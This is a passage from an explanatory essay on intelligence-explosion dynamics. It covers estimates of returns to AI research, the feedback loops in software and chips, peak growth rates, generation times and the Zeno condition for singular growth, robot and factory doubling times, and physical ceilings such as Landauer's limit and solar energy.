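They also check the result by counting only efficiency gains, which avoids quantifying the value of more capable models. This gives an r of roughly 1 to 2, which they call broadly consistent with 1.2. But the check omits the downward adjustments for experiments, hardware and falling returns. Applying just the first two would reduce the range to 0.4 to 0.8.

To allow for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range from a third of their median to three times it, 0.4 to 3.6, and treat every doubling within it as equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, so they estimate a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. That estimate reflects their judgement about the range and is not separate evidence.

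*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same parameter and sets its default to 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues' results across several fields. That is close to 1.2, but it comes from the same historical data without Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, so it doesn't confirm them.

### Estimates for language models

Computer vision is only a proxy for language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill try to estimate the returns for language models directly. Measuring research effort by published papers, they get a central estimate above 1, higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty is so large that the ranges for all three fields overlap.

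Their other method uses data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, spending on compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill assume that compute makes up about two-thirds of the research input. With growth rates expressed as natural logarithms, the returns to labour and compute together are:

λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This figure is the return when both inputs grow. In a software intelligence explosion only AI labour would grow, so the figure has to be multiplied by labour's share of one third, which gives an r of about 0.3. The same correction brings all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

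Even if software efficiency improves sixfold a year, as more recent estimates suggest, r rises only to about 0.5, assuming inputs grow as before.

Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by a quarter to account for fixed compute, whereas Ho and Whitfill cut theirs by two-thirds. The cuts differ because they disagree about which experiments matter. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that companies can't run more of those than before. If so, the number of these experiments hasn't been growing, and past progress should be attributed to labour. Dividing OpenAI's software growth by its staff growth then gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

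So the same company's data can give an r of 0.3 or 1.3, depending on how one counts compute. Neither figure includes the extra value of more capable models, which Davidson and Houlden treat as a doubling. Whitfill and Wu had the same problem when they tried to measure the compute bottleneck, and got opposite answers from raw compute and from large experiments.

Other errors make the estimate of r too low. OpenAI's engineers use ideas from universities and other companies, where research has probably grown more slowly. Including that work would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant. To get better evidence, they propose testing how often methods developed in small training runs also work in large ones.

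We can't infer the value of r from the recent acceleration at AI companies either. That acceleration happened while staff and compute were growing and AI was taking over more of the work, whereas r describes what would happen once AI's share of the work can't rise any further.

### Chips and the combined odds

The two hardware loops look more likely to accelerate than the software loop. Davidson and colleagues give very rough probabilities that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, provided that people do nothing to slow it down:

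| Feedback loop | View of r | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | about 80% |

For chip technology, they start from an estimate that computing power per dollar has recently doubled five times for each doubling of research inputs. Human intellectual work makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which reduces r to 3. Better chips let companies train more capable models, which might double r to 6. They then lower it to about 4 because the easier ideas are running out, and somewhat further because many experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching their physical limits.

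The probability is only 65%, even though an r anywhere near 4 would leave a wide margin. This may reflect doubt that the historical trend will continue at all, since chipmakers could run into those limits before AI takes over their research.

In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which by itself gives an r of 1. Any improvement in robot technology pushes r higher. Scarce raw materials could pull it below 1, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

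When several loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add up their r values. Suppose that doubling cumulative research effort doubles software 0.7 times and chip performance 0.6 times. A company's AI workforce depends on software multiplied by computing power, so it doubles 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 times. Because this sum is above 1, progress accelerates, though neither loop would produce acceleration alone.

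On this basis they put the probability of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. Both figures would be higher if the loops were independent. The chance that at least one of the three passes the threshold by itself would then be 96.5%, before adding any r values together. But the same problem could weaken several loops at once. If extra compute stops making AI more intelligent, both hardware loops weaken. If extra intelligence does little for research, because experiments or other obstacles limit its speed, all three loops weaken.

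A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues covers several research sectors at once and adds the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces singular growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. An r slightly below 1 for software would therefore not rule out acceleration for AI as a whole, but the acceleration would depend on the slower hardware loops.

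### How long a measured value holds

All of these estimates describe the past or the moment when AI takes over research, but returns to research should fall as software approaches whatever limit it has. Davidson and Houlden assume that r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. They say this could easily be wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse early or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

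The assumption has a large effect on their median case. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls to 1 after a sixth of that distance, or less than two orders of magnitude. By the rule for doubling times, the pace of software progress rises by only about 15% over that stretch before it starts to fall. On these numbers, almost all of the extra speed comes from the initial speed-up, and dramatic acceleration requires an r well above the median.

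The need to train new models from scratch also makes acceleration more gradual, though it leaves the threshold at r = 1. As progress gets faster, training runs have to get shorter or they will delay further progress, so companies would have to use some of their software gains to speed up training. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if the pace of progress would otherwise double with every five doublings of software, it would instead double with every six.

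A deeper problem is that the growth law sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could improve software a thousandfold in five minutes. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can do useful work at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they learn.

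Better tools can raise this ceiling. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents already does so, and AI researchers may be much easier to organise than people because they can share their work instantly. Trammell expects a large jump when they take over. What happens after that depends on how fast the ceiling continues to rise:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds.
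- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, only later.
- If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can make progress faster but not keep accelerating it.

In Trammell's model, therefore, a past r above 1 no longer means that AI labour working with fixed inputs will produce an explosion, though a past r below 1 still rules one out. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

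Ord's objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is more general. Economists' models assume that AI's rate of improvement follows a power law in its capability, with the same exponent at every level. If that is true, the exponent measured at one level applies at all of them. If not, returns above 1 over some range show only that progress accelerates over that range. They could fall below 1 later, and returns that are below 1 today could rise. Whether growth is singular depends on the entire curve, including levels of capability nobody has observed.

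This matters less in practice than in the mathematics. If returns stayed above 1 until software was a million times better, the consequences would be enormous even if progress slowed afterwards. But the estimates don't establish even that, because most of them cover improvements far smaller than a millionfold, and they come from periods when people did the research.

Ord still counts a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. But behaviour near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Estimates for software fall on both sides of 1, so Ord advises looking at other evidence as well, such as whether returns are rising or falling and how far companies can shorten each round of improvement.

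## Peak growth rate: how fast progress could become

The peak growth rate is the highest percentage growth rate that AI progress reaches at any time, however briefly. It is separate from the level AI finally reaches. If effective compute doubled every day for ten days and then stopped growing, it would end up about 1,000 times higher. If it doubled every year for 20 years, it would end up about a million times higher, despite a much lower peak growth rate.

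Percentage growth can also peak before absolute growth does. A quantity that rises from 10 to 20 one year and to 35 the next gains more in the second year, but its growth rate falls from 100% to 75%.

### The estimate of 100 times the recent pace

Davidson and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, which would mean effective compute doubling every day or so. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, it takes three years, or roughly 150 weeks, to grow a thousandfold. With daily doublings it would take ten days, or about 1.5 weeks, and 150 divided by 1.5 is 100. (Without the rounding, the answer is 110.)

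Daily doubling was proposed as a very fast rate, then checked against anything that would rule it out. It was not derived from a law of nature, and it is presented as conceivable, not as a forecast. How much faster it is than current growth depends on the baseline. Daily doubling is 74 times as fast if effective compute now grows thirtyfold a year, and 141 times as fast if it grows sixfold.

If software efficiency and computing power each doubled every two days, effective compute would double daily, so no single feedback loop has to produce daily doubling on its own.

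The evidence for software comes from improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting or better tools. Developers can build and test some of these in a day. Epoch AI estimated that a selection of such improvements each raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, or 2.3 to 4.9 doublings. One new improvement of that size every day would be more than enough.

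It would be hard to keep finding improvements that double AI performance every day without training a new model. Davidson and colleagues expect these improvements to run into diminishing returns, after which the pace would depend on how long training takes. If it took 90 days and nothing else improved in the meantime, each model would have to be 2^90, or about 10^27, times as good as the last to average one doubling a day. Sustaining that rate would therefore require training new models in days rather than months.

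Daily doubling also requires far more acceleration than in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where software doubles every 11 days just after automation. If r stayed at their median of 1.2, software would need about 70 more doublings, a 10^21-fold improvement, before it doubled daily. If r stayed at 3.6, the top of their range, it would need 16 doublings, which would take about 75 days. Both calculations understate the improvement needed, because r should fall as software improves.

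Davidson and colleagues say it is hard to know whether daily doubling is possible for chip technology. Printing a large stock of new chips now takes many months. If factories could make chips in a day, they see no obvious reason why chip technology couldn't improve as fast as the other two loops, so this part of the estimate depends on how fast chips can be produced.

For chip production, their precedent is the fruit fly. At 29°C, a fly takes about seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become 202 in eight days if every egg survived, doubling every 1.2 days. Each new fly has a brain, so biology can already double a stock of computing hardware in about a day.

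A fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and Davidson and colleagues accept that flexible computing hardware might take longer to make. Flies also start with food that other organisms have produced, while a self-sufficient chip industry has to start with ore. But evolution did not select for copying computing power as fast as possible, so machines designed for that purpose might do so faster than flies. The example shows that fast replication is physically possible for one kind of computer, but it is weak evidence about how long a chip factory would take to replicate.

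### The larger multipliers behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give much higher figures than 100. Their forecast lies behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and it estimates how much each kind of AI would speed up software progress:

| AI system | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person at AI research | 250 times |
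| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

The figure of 25 replaces the 417 that came from adding up specific gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 was too high, and two survey-based methods had given 26 and 24.

The highest multiplier in the scenario's published list is 2,000, though an early reader put the maximum at a million-fold. A million does appear in the forecast, but as the upper end of a range for how many years people would need, without AI's help, to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence. At a million times the recent pace, effective compute would double about every ten seconds.

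The gap between 100 and 2,000 comes partly from different baselines. Davidson and colleagues compare future progress with the pace of recent years. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare it with the progress people would make at the same future moment without AI's help, using the same computing power. By then the easier ideas would already have been found, so people without AI would make progress much more slowly than they do today.

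Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, each tenfold improvement in software makes further improvements about 1.8 times as hard to find. After eight such improvements, people alone would make progress at about a hundredth of today's pace, so AI that was 2,000 times as fast as those people would improve software only about 20 times as fast as today. If AI were instead a million times as fast, progress would slow to 100 times today's pace only after about 16 tenfold improvements, which is more than Davidson and colleagues think software has room for.

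The rest of the gap comes from differing views of how much better judgement could help. In the survey of eight researchers that Davidson cites, better choices of experiment accounted for a factor of 3.25 in the roughly sixfold gain from having only the best staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI at the limits of intelligence could make research at least 1,000 times as productive as the best people could, just by choosing experiments better. They assume this because they see no sharp fall in returns among the best human researchers, which is weak evidence for such a large extrapolation. Davidson and colleagues start from how long it takes to carry out an improvement, and even a perfectly chosen experiment takes time to run.

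At one point in the *AI 2027* scenario, a shortage of compute for experiments limits the speed-up in algorithmic progress to 50-fold, even though 300,000 copies of an AI system are working on it, each better at AI research than any person and thinking 50 times as fast. The forecast comes with a warning that it relies heavily on intuition. Its developers have since replaced it with the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicts that AI will speed up research less before full automation.

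### Generation time

The time it takes to go round the feedback loop once limits the growth rate, but most models of an intelligence explosion leave this limit out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this time the generation time, and it is separate from the gain. If the loop includes training a new AI model, the generation time is the time needed to design and train that model.

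Doubling time combines the length of the loop with the size of the gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(level after the loop / level before it)

A loop that takes one second and doubles AI's capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. But the two can behave very differently in the long run, as an invented example shows. In the example, AI capability, A, starts at 1, and a new model arrives every three months. Each new model raises capability from A to A + A², so the gains quickly become enormous.

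| Months | A | Generation time | Doubling time over the latest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 2 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 3 months | 1.9 months |
| 9 | 42 | 3 months | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 3 months | 17 days |
| 15 | 3,263,442 | 3 months | 8 days |

After three years, A has more than 800 digits, and over the latest loop it doubled about every 1.6 hours. It is still finite, because only 12 models have arrived and each added a finite amount. The same is true at any later date, so a loop of fixed length can never produce singular growth, however large the gains. A loop whose length varies but never falls below some minimum cannot produce it either.

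In a continuous model, by contrast, if A grows at a rate of A² per three months and every gain feeds back immediately, A reaches infinity after three months. Such models are good approximations when the feedback loop is very short. For instance, when a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, and treating it as continuous usually causes little error. But the steps in AI development can last months or years.

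Even in continuous models, super-exponential growth is not always singular. If A grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the sum of the time spent at each level:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards

The integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A × log A. In the second case, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Economists usually miss this case because they model f(A) as a power of A. A rising growth rate alone does not show that growth is singular. For example, if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still be finite on every future date.

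### The condition for singular growth

Singular growth needs infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions both hold. In symbols, T₁ is the length of the first loop, T₂ the length of the second and so on, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on are the gains:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever shorter stages.

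The proof has three cases. If the loop lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make A infinite. If the gains add up to a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many loops. But if the loop lengths add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then.

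Growth that easily meets one condition but fails the other is not singular. Suppose the loops last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. These lengths shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so growth is not singular even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the loops shrink slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to A. After a million loops, A has gained only about 14. But the loop lengths add up to about 101 years and the gains add up to infinity, so growth is singular even though each loop adds less than the one before.

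The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simpler example in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling every two years or so, thanks to the work of human engineers. Suppose AI running on those computers takes over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes half a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on:

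2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computing speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. The twentieth doubling would finish two minutes before then. It would take only two minutes, in which the AI researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that computers don't need to improve exponentially for their speed to become infinite in a finite time. This would also happen if the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

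Hardly anyone expects the real process to reach infinity. Chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital, and physical limits apply to both the chips and the speed of making them. The date at which a model predicts infinite progress is useful mainly as a sign that something the model leaves out must start to limit progress before then.

### A shortest possible loop

Ord thinks the limit most likely to take over is a minimum generation time. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Others take months, such as improving the first stage of a model's training, or seconds, such as an AI rewriting the tools around it. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of gains if everything else stays the same. The slower loops may become much shorter, but each probably has some step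 that can't be shortened below a certain time.

Solomonoff's example changes completely if a new generation of chips always takes at least a month:

| Doubling | Months needed, no minimum | Finished after | Months needed, one-month minimum | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 months | 24 | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 months | 12 | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 months | 6 | 42 months |
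| 4th | 3 | 45 months | 3 | 45 months |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 months | 1.5 | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 months | 1 | 47.5 months |
| 7th | 0.38 | 47.63 months | 1 | 48.5 months |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. At 48 months, computing speed is infinite in the first version and 64 times its starting level in the second. From the sixth doubling on, speed in the second version doubles once a month, so its growth becomes exponential instead of super-exponential, though still very fast at about 4,000-fold a year.

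This happens because each loop multiplies computing speed by the same amount. Once the loops stop getting shorter, the growth rate stops rising, and its peak equals the gain per loop (measured in doublings) divided by the length of the shortest loop. If each loop instead added a fixed amount of speed, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain per loop kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential but could not reach infinity in finite time.

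Ord considers fixed percentage gains quite plausible, and on that assumption an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. Human research drives exponential growth at the familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The loops reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine-driven rate.
4. AI capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until the curve is flat.

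The growth rate peaks at the end of the second phase and stays near that peak through much of the third. Growth could be dangerously fast without reaching a singularity. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shrinking generation times would show that the second phase was under way, and how much further they could shrink would help indicate the peak.

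### How fast robots and factories could double

Minimum loop lengths matter most for chip production, where the loop includes mines, power stations and factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to speed up in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise output about tenfold through better management, more skilful work and more people in manual jobs. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Finally, machines become very small, because small things are generally faster to build.

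They make two rough estimates of how fast the first fully autonomous robots could double, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour:

- American factories produce goods each year worth about half as much as the factories' own buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to reproduce themselves. AI management might make that two to four times as fast.
- A humanoid robot that did a productive worker's job could earn back its cost in about five months. Other bottlenecks raise this to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour for building the robots brings it back to about a year.

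In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar answer with much more detailed data. He uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it concentrated on making more of the equipment used in production. The estimate assumes full automation but no other new technology.

| Costs included, each added to those above | Doubling time with factories running day and night, with normal downtime | Doubling time with no downtime |
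|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The energy row may be too optimistic. When Binder models a switch to solar power with batteries, the economy takes about 1.5 years to double even before he adds delays or consumption. The same delay also means more lost growth when the economy is growing faster. In an economy that doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up equipment that could otherwise have more than doubled. Shorter building times are possible, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

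The estimates that agree on a doubling time of about a year are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method. The estimates also describe an economy already organised for growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow that fast immediately, and Binder estimates that shifting production would take several years.

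Even then, doubling every year would be slower than the recent fivefold annual growth in compute used to train leading models, though part of that growth came from companies taking a larger share of the world's chips. To double daily, chip production would have to grow hundreds of times as fast as in Binder's basic estimate.

Better methods could provide some of that. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) allows for changes such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and gives a doubling time of four to eight months. Every industry also needs energy, which *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) identifies as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because no economy can keep doubling faster than its power stations can produce the energy needed to replace them. Binder's minimal solar design, whose capacity could double in weeks, would loosen that limit.

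Davidson and Hadshar go further by assuming that robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, as many other products have. They estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. Taken literally, this estimate repeats Solomonoff's pattern. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the total time approaches six years as the doublings continue.

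Limited energy would stop the process before it reached infinity. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots that used as little energy as a human body. Starting from about 100,000 humanoid robots, that leaves room for 30 doublings. By the end, the doubling time would be about six days if it halved after every five doublings, nine hours if it halved after every three, and a thirtieth of a second if it halved after every one. The last figure is absurd, so the cost trend can't hold over the whole range. Some essential kind of machine might also get cheaper much more slowly than robots do and limit how fast everything else could grow.

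We can check these numbers against how quickly living things multiply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the fastest plausible doubling time for robots is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria, which are simpler, could double in as little as about 500 seconds, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), though in extreme environments they can take almost a hundred million times as long.

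Larger and more complex organisms generally take longer to reproduce, and robots that rebuilt an industrial economy would have to do far more than a fly or a bacterium. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested avoiding this delay by quickly growing huge numbers of fly-sized machines, then merging them into large robots through something like metamorphosis. But metamorphosis rebuilds the body of a single insect, while the proposed process would have to join millions of separate machines into a working robot.

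## Plateau: how far progress could go before it stops

The plateau is the level at which AI progress stops. Forethought's fifth question is how far that level is above the first AI that fully automates research. This distance is usually measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, each of which is about a year of progress at the recent pace. A plateau 12 orders of magnitude higher would take about 12 years to reach at that pace, though AI-driven research might get there much sooner.

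Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much AI could improve before physics prevents further progress. For example, no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top expert. The note leaves out regulation, diminishing returns and anything else that might stop progress earlier, because physical limits are easier to analyse. Its figures are therefore estimates of the maximum possible progress and don't predict how much will happen.

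### Kinds of ceiling

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, most of them well below the limits of intelligence itself:

| Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and can't predict some chaotic systems |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star to supply energy |
| Hardware design | The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows |
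| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program |
| Training data | Data may be lacking for skills that people can't put into words |
| The starting AI | The first self-improving system may have weaknesses that halt its progress early |

Regulation could cap progress at any level. Diminishing returns can slow progress almost to nothing even when large improvements are still possible, so they don't necessarily set a limit.

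Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop far below the first of these ceilings, and that explosions with different starting points might end at different levels. Writers sometimes assume that an explosion would end only at that first ceiling, so they picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

A ceiling can also be hard to see in advance. The standard equation for growth that levels off is:

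dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling, and the percentage growth rate is k × (1 − A/K). Growth is at 99.9% of its full rate when A is a thousandth of the ceiling, and at 90% when A is a tenth of it. If the ceiling were 12 orders of magnitude above the starting level, the growth rate would hardly change over the first 11. Davidson and Houlden's model behaves quite differently because returns to research fall with every doubling from the start.

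### The room left in software

Estimates of how far software could improve start from the human brain, which seems to learn far more efficiently than AI does. Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a person who takes thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, to become an expert uses about 10^24 operations.

They then suppose that a company uses 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can automate all of the company's research, and that each operation is as useful in the running AI as in an expert's brain. On these assumptions, the brain learns 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI (10^28 / 10^24), so AI could gain four orders of magnitude just by catching up. Both inputs are uncertain, so they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gap for language models at very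 roughly 100,000 times, or five orders of magnitude.

Software could also surpass the brain. Davidson and Houlden guess at seven sources of further gains:

| Possible gain over the brain | Guess |
|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data, since AI can study its subject day and night | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data, such as expert teaching and examples of superhuman work | 3 to 300 times |
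| Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals between parts of the brain | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the genetic variants that make some people more intelligent, and extending them | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination, since AI systems could share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and the high guesses to about 10^14, or 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

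Forethought's note uses the same range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain but assumes a larger training run of 10^29 operations, which it projected for GPT-6 in March 2025. That projection does not describe the GPT-6 models that OpenAI has since released. With the larger run, the gap to the brain is five orders of magnitude and the total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The other range has a midpoint of 11, but this agreement is weak evidence for either estimate because they share most of their guesses.

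Both describe how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. There may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given capability. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 needs to produce a single word.

### Weak points in the software estimate

The guess about data accounts for up to five orders of magnitude, and it depends on a long extrapolation. DeepMind researchers working on a language model named Chinchilla found that training is most efficient with about 20 pieces of text for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. By the Chinchilla rule, it should take in two million times as much data. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained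 on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation. But the rule comes from language models, and the best balance between size and data may be completely different for a brain.

Some of the gains seem to overlap. More data and more relevant data both remedy the same shortage. The genetic variants that make some people more intelligent may work partly by improving the brain's learning algorithm, which has its own row in the table. But the size of the correction is arbitrary. Davidson and Houlden first gave the high total as 12. When a reader pointed out that their guesses added up to 14, they corrected the total but left the cap at 10.

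Other readers thought the range was too narrow. One asked why a better learning algorithm should give a 3 to 30 times gain and not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that this row covered all the improvements not listed elsewhere and was especially ungrounded. He had asked people to guess how large the gains might be, then had others review the guesses. He agreed that a much wider range would be fair, and that it would make a very dramatic explosion more likely.

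He also tested a higher cap of 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The chance of more than three years of progress within one year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%. The distance to the limit therefore matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes.

Davidson and Houlden cite history as a reason for scepticism about the largest gains. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of models at GPT-2's level improved about a hundredfold in three years, and found no examples of much bigger gains. But that figure measures the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed capability, where there is less room to improve. A reader also noted that transistors became about eight orders of magnitude cheaper between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas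 these guesses start from the brain.

The gap between AI and the brain may be smaller than Davidson and Houlden assumed. According to backslashN's Shortform (2026), Anthropic's figure of fewer than 10^26 training operations for most of its 2026 Claude models includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have used more. If 10^26 operations were enough for AI that could automate research, the gap would be two orders of magnitude instead of four. Some of the gains that Davidson and Houlden expected after full automation would then have come before it.

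### Chips and Landauer's limit

Forethought measures chip technology by the number of operations a chip performs per joule, which is about 10^13 today. Epoch AI estimates that current types of chip could improve about 200-fold.

Landauer's limit sets a much higher ceiling. It is the minimum energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information, and it equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

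Ordinary arithmetic erases information because the answer doesn't reveal the inputs. For example, 5 + 3 and 6 + 2 both give 8. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

That is 3 million times today's figure, or 6.5 orders of magnitude; Forethought gives about 6. Using 16-bit numbers would lower the result by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could in principle exceed the limit, because it keeps enough information to run every step backwards and so erases nothing.

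It is much less certain that engineers could get close to the limit. The brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 operations a second it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is about five times as efficient as today's chips, but almost six orders of magnitude below the limit. The brain therefore provides no evidence that most of the improvement between today's chips and the limit is achievable.

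### Chip production and the supply of energy

For chip production, Forethought asks how much energy AI chips could use. Data centres consume 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and 10% to 20% of them work on AI, so AI chips use about 0.1% to 0.3%. The estimate then has three steps:

- AI's share of energy could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.
- Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Together with the larger share, that gives 300,000 times as much energy for AI, or about five orders of magnitude.
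- Solar collectors in space could capture the sun's entire output, about a billion times more again. That adds nine orders of magnitude.

The second step would mean capturing roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which people might well refuse to allow. The third would mean surrounding the sun with collectors. Going further would require other stars. Our galaxy has about 200 billion of them, which would add 11 orders of magnitude, but Ord points out that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. The volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth couldn't continue.

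### Adding the loops together

Effective compute is the product of software, chip efficiency and the energy available for chips, so their orders of magnitude are added together. The last column replaces Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software with Davidson and Houlden's range.

| Feedback loops | Forethought's sum | Total | Total with 6 to 16 for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 6 to 16 |
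| Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 | 18 | 12 to 22 |
| All three, with energy from Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 | 17 to 27 |
| All three, with the sun's whole output | 12 + 6 + 5 + 9 | 32 | 26 to 36 |

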